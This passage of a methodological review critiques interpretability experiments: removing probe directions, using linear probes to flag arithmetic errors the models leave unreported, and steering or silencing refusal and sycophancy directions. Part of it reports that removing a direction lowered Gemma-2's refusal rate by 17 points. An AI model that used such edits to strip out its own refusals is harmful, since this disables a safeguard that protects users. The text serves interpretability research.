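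### Removing many directions from Jiang's models

Jiang instead removed probe directions one after another, up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, at the first layer where the target was clearly readable. These are the averages for two kinds of model:

| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Task accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% (50%) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
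| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19.4% (17%) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Permutations, Mamba | 97 | 22.2% (17%) | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4% (9%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Brackets, Mamba | 100 | 44.6% (9%) | 69.9% | 30.7% |

Jiang concludes that the models needed the readable information. For parity and permutations, this result was almost guaranteed, because in most of those models the target became clearly readable only at the last layer. The target was also the answer the model was about to give, so deleting it just before the output layer should destroy performance.

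The bracket results are more informative, because Jiang removed the directions at the first layer of the transformer and the third layer of Mamba. Removing 100 random directions was also destructive, but at 32 directions the transformer lost 83% and Mamba 56%, compared with less than 4% for random directions.

Jiang removed 23 directions at the last layer of a Mamba model that performs the parity task. The model lost no accuracy, although a new probe reached only 51.4%. Jiang presents this as a model solving the task when the target is no longer linearly readable. But a model's output layer is usually close to a linear probe, so if the output was still correct, the new probe may have missed a signal that was there.

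Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Removing up to 256 directions reduced their parity performance by 71% and 89%, respectively, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 2.4%. Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 parity and bracket runs, so the removal was usually incomplete.

Removing one direction reduced performance most at a different layer from the one with the best probe score. In Mamba-130M on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), where removing a direction reduced performance by 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the reduction was 46%. A depth profile of probe scores therefore doesn't show where an intervention will have the largest effect.

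Removing a direction can also have no effect because the activations barely vary along it. Researchers who train a probe on standardised activations have to divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation before applying the direction to the original activations. This gives large weights to coordinates that hardly change. For parity in Mamba-130M, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing it lowered performance by 0.02%. Yet replacing the whole activation at the second-to-last layer with the one from another input produced 97.5% of the change in output expected from that input.

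### Arithmetic errors that the model doesn't report

A probe could be useful as a monitor even if the model's answer doesn't depend on what the probe reads. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests this with multi-step arithmetic problems in which the researchers inserted a wrong intermediate result. In all five model settings, linear probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The best measure based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.69. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often with either.

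The probes may partly detect unusual numbers, although the title suggests that the models know about the errors. A probe on the average activation already had an AUROC of about 0.91 at the embedding layer. The model hasn't processed anything at that layer, so the inserted numbers and units must have been enough to identify many errors. The paper's explanation, that the average includes tokens after the model has processed the error, does not account for this result. Probes also detected types of error left out of their training data, with AUROCs of at least 0.916, so they did not depend on cues specific to one type.

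Among the corrupted problems, the same probes could not predict which errors would spoil an otherwise correct final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). They were trained to detect inserted errors, and a probe trained directly on failures might do better. There were also few failures to predict, at most about 25, because the published percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition and Qwen3-4B solved only about 25 of those without an inserted error.

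The researchers then used the probe to trigger three kinds of correction. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Response to an alarm | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Generate the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four next steps and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the sampling method corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong. These numbers are too small to show that the method is safe. Comparing the method with a random choice among the four samples would show whether the probe helped.

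Regenerating the previous step reduced the share of problems the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise proportionally. The paper takes this as evidence that the probe's direction may not be the immediate cause of the wrong answers, but the evidence is weak because regeneration changed the text as well as the direction. The paper claims only that the errors are decodable.

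### Different directions for detecting, steering and silencing

According to a proposal posted on an online forum in 2026, a direction can be good for detecting a behaviour and for steering the model by moving activations, yet useless for silencing the behaviour by removing the direction. Its tests covered refusal and sycophancy in four model families and compared logistic regression weights with the difference between class means.

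In Gemma-2, removing the mean difference direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic regression direction lowered it as intended. For sycophancy in Llama-3, only removing the mean difference direction worked. The suggested explanation is that the mean difference also includes features that accompany the behaviour, such as formality. After the largest source of variation within the classes was removed and the means were recomputed, removing the new mean difference direction lowered Gemma-2's refusal rate by 17 points.

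The proposal uses the angle between the original and recomputed mean differences to choose one of them, then tests whether removing it changes the behaviour. Of the 22 cases, 17 had a working direction, and the procedure found one in all 17 and gave a warning in the other five. But the author chose the cutoff for the angle using the same cases. The post also states that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists 0.49 for one Mistral direction.

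A more basic problem is that the post treats silencing as proof that the model needs the feature, without training a new probe after removal. If silencing fails, the model may have used another copy of the feature, as in Jiang's experiments. If it succeeds, the behaviour is sensitive to that direction, which is useful for controlling it, but the model may still be able to work without the feature.

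### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Removal leaves the output unchanged, but a new probe succeeds | The output doesn't depend on that one direction | The model uses another copy of the target |
| Removal changes the output, but a new probe succeeds | The output is sensitive to that direction | The model could use the target in another form |
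| Removal leaves the output unchanged, and a new probe fails | The model doesn't need a linearly readable target at that layer | It uses a nonlinear form, or used the target earlier |
| Removal does more damage than random removal, and a new probe fails | The model needs something in the removed directions | It needs a correlated property instead of the target |
| Random removal does as much damage | Nothing specific about the target | The edit damages the model in general |
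| Moving activations changes the output as predicted | The direction can control the output | The model doesn't normally use it |
| Moving activations has no effect | The output is insensitive to that edit | The push was too small or in the wrong direction |
| Swapping whole activations transfers the answer | The activation contains what the answer depends on | Another property in it was responsible |

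Restoring a removed property can help separate the effect of losing it from unrelated damage. After removing a property from BERT, Elazar and colleagues supplied its correct labels and retrained the word-prediction layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to 97.3% when the property was part of speech (12 tags), but only to 73.8% when it was grammatical relations, so removing the relations had also destroyed other information.

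Researchers can also use independent probes to check what an edit changed. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited whether BERT's activations encoded a singular or plural subject. They used probes to score each edit's success from 0 to 1. Moving activations to the opposite value scored 1.00, but repeated removal scored only 0.33. Both edits used the same kind of classifier directions. However, Canby and colleagues did not retrain the checking probes on edited activations, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a surviving copy of the original value, and the low score for removal may partly reflect activations unlike any the probes were trained on.

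An edit can also change a model's answers without causing general damage or affecting the intended property. *Decodability is Not Causality* removed 16 features shared by a truth probe and the model, which changed 90 of 800 answers. The model still answered every question with "True" or "False", but 86 of the changes were from "True" to "False". Removing the features mainly made the model say "False" more often, whether or not the statement was true.
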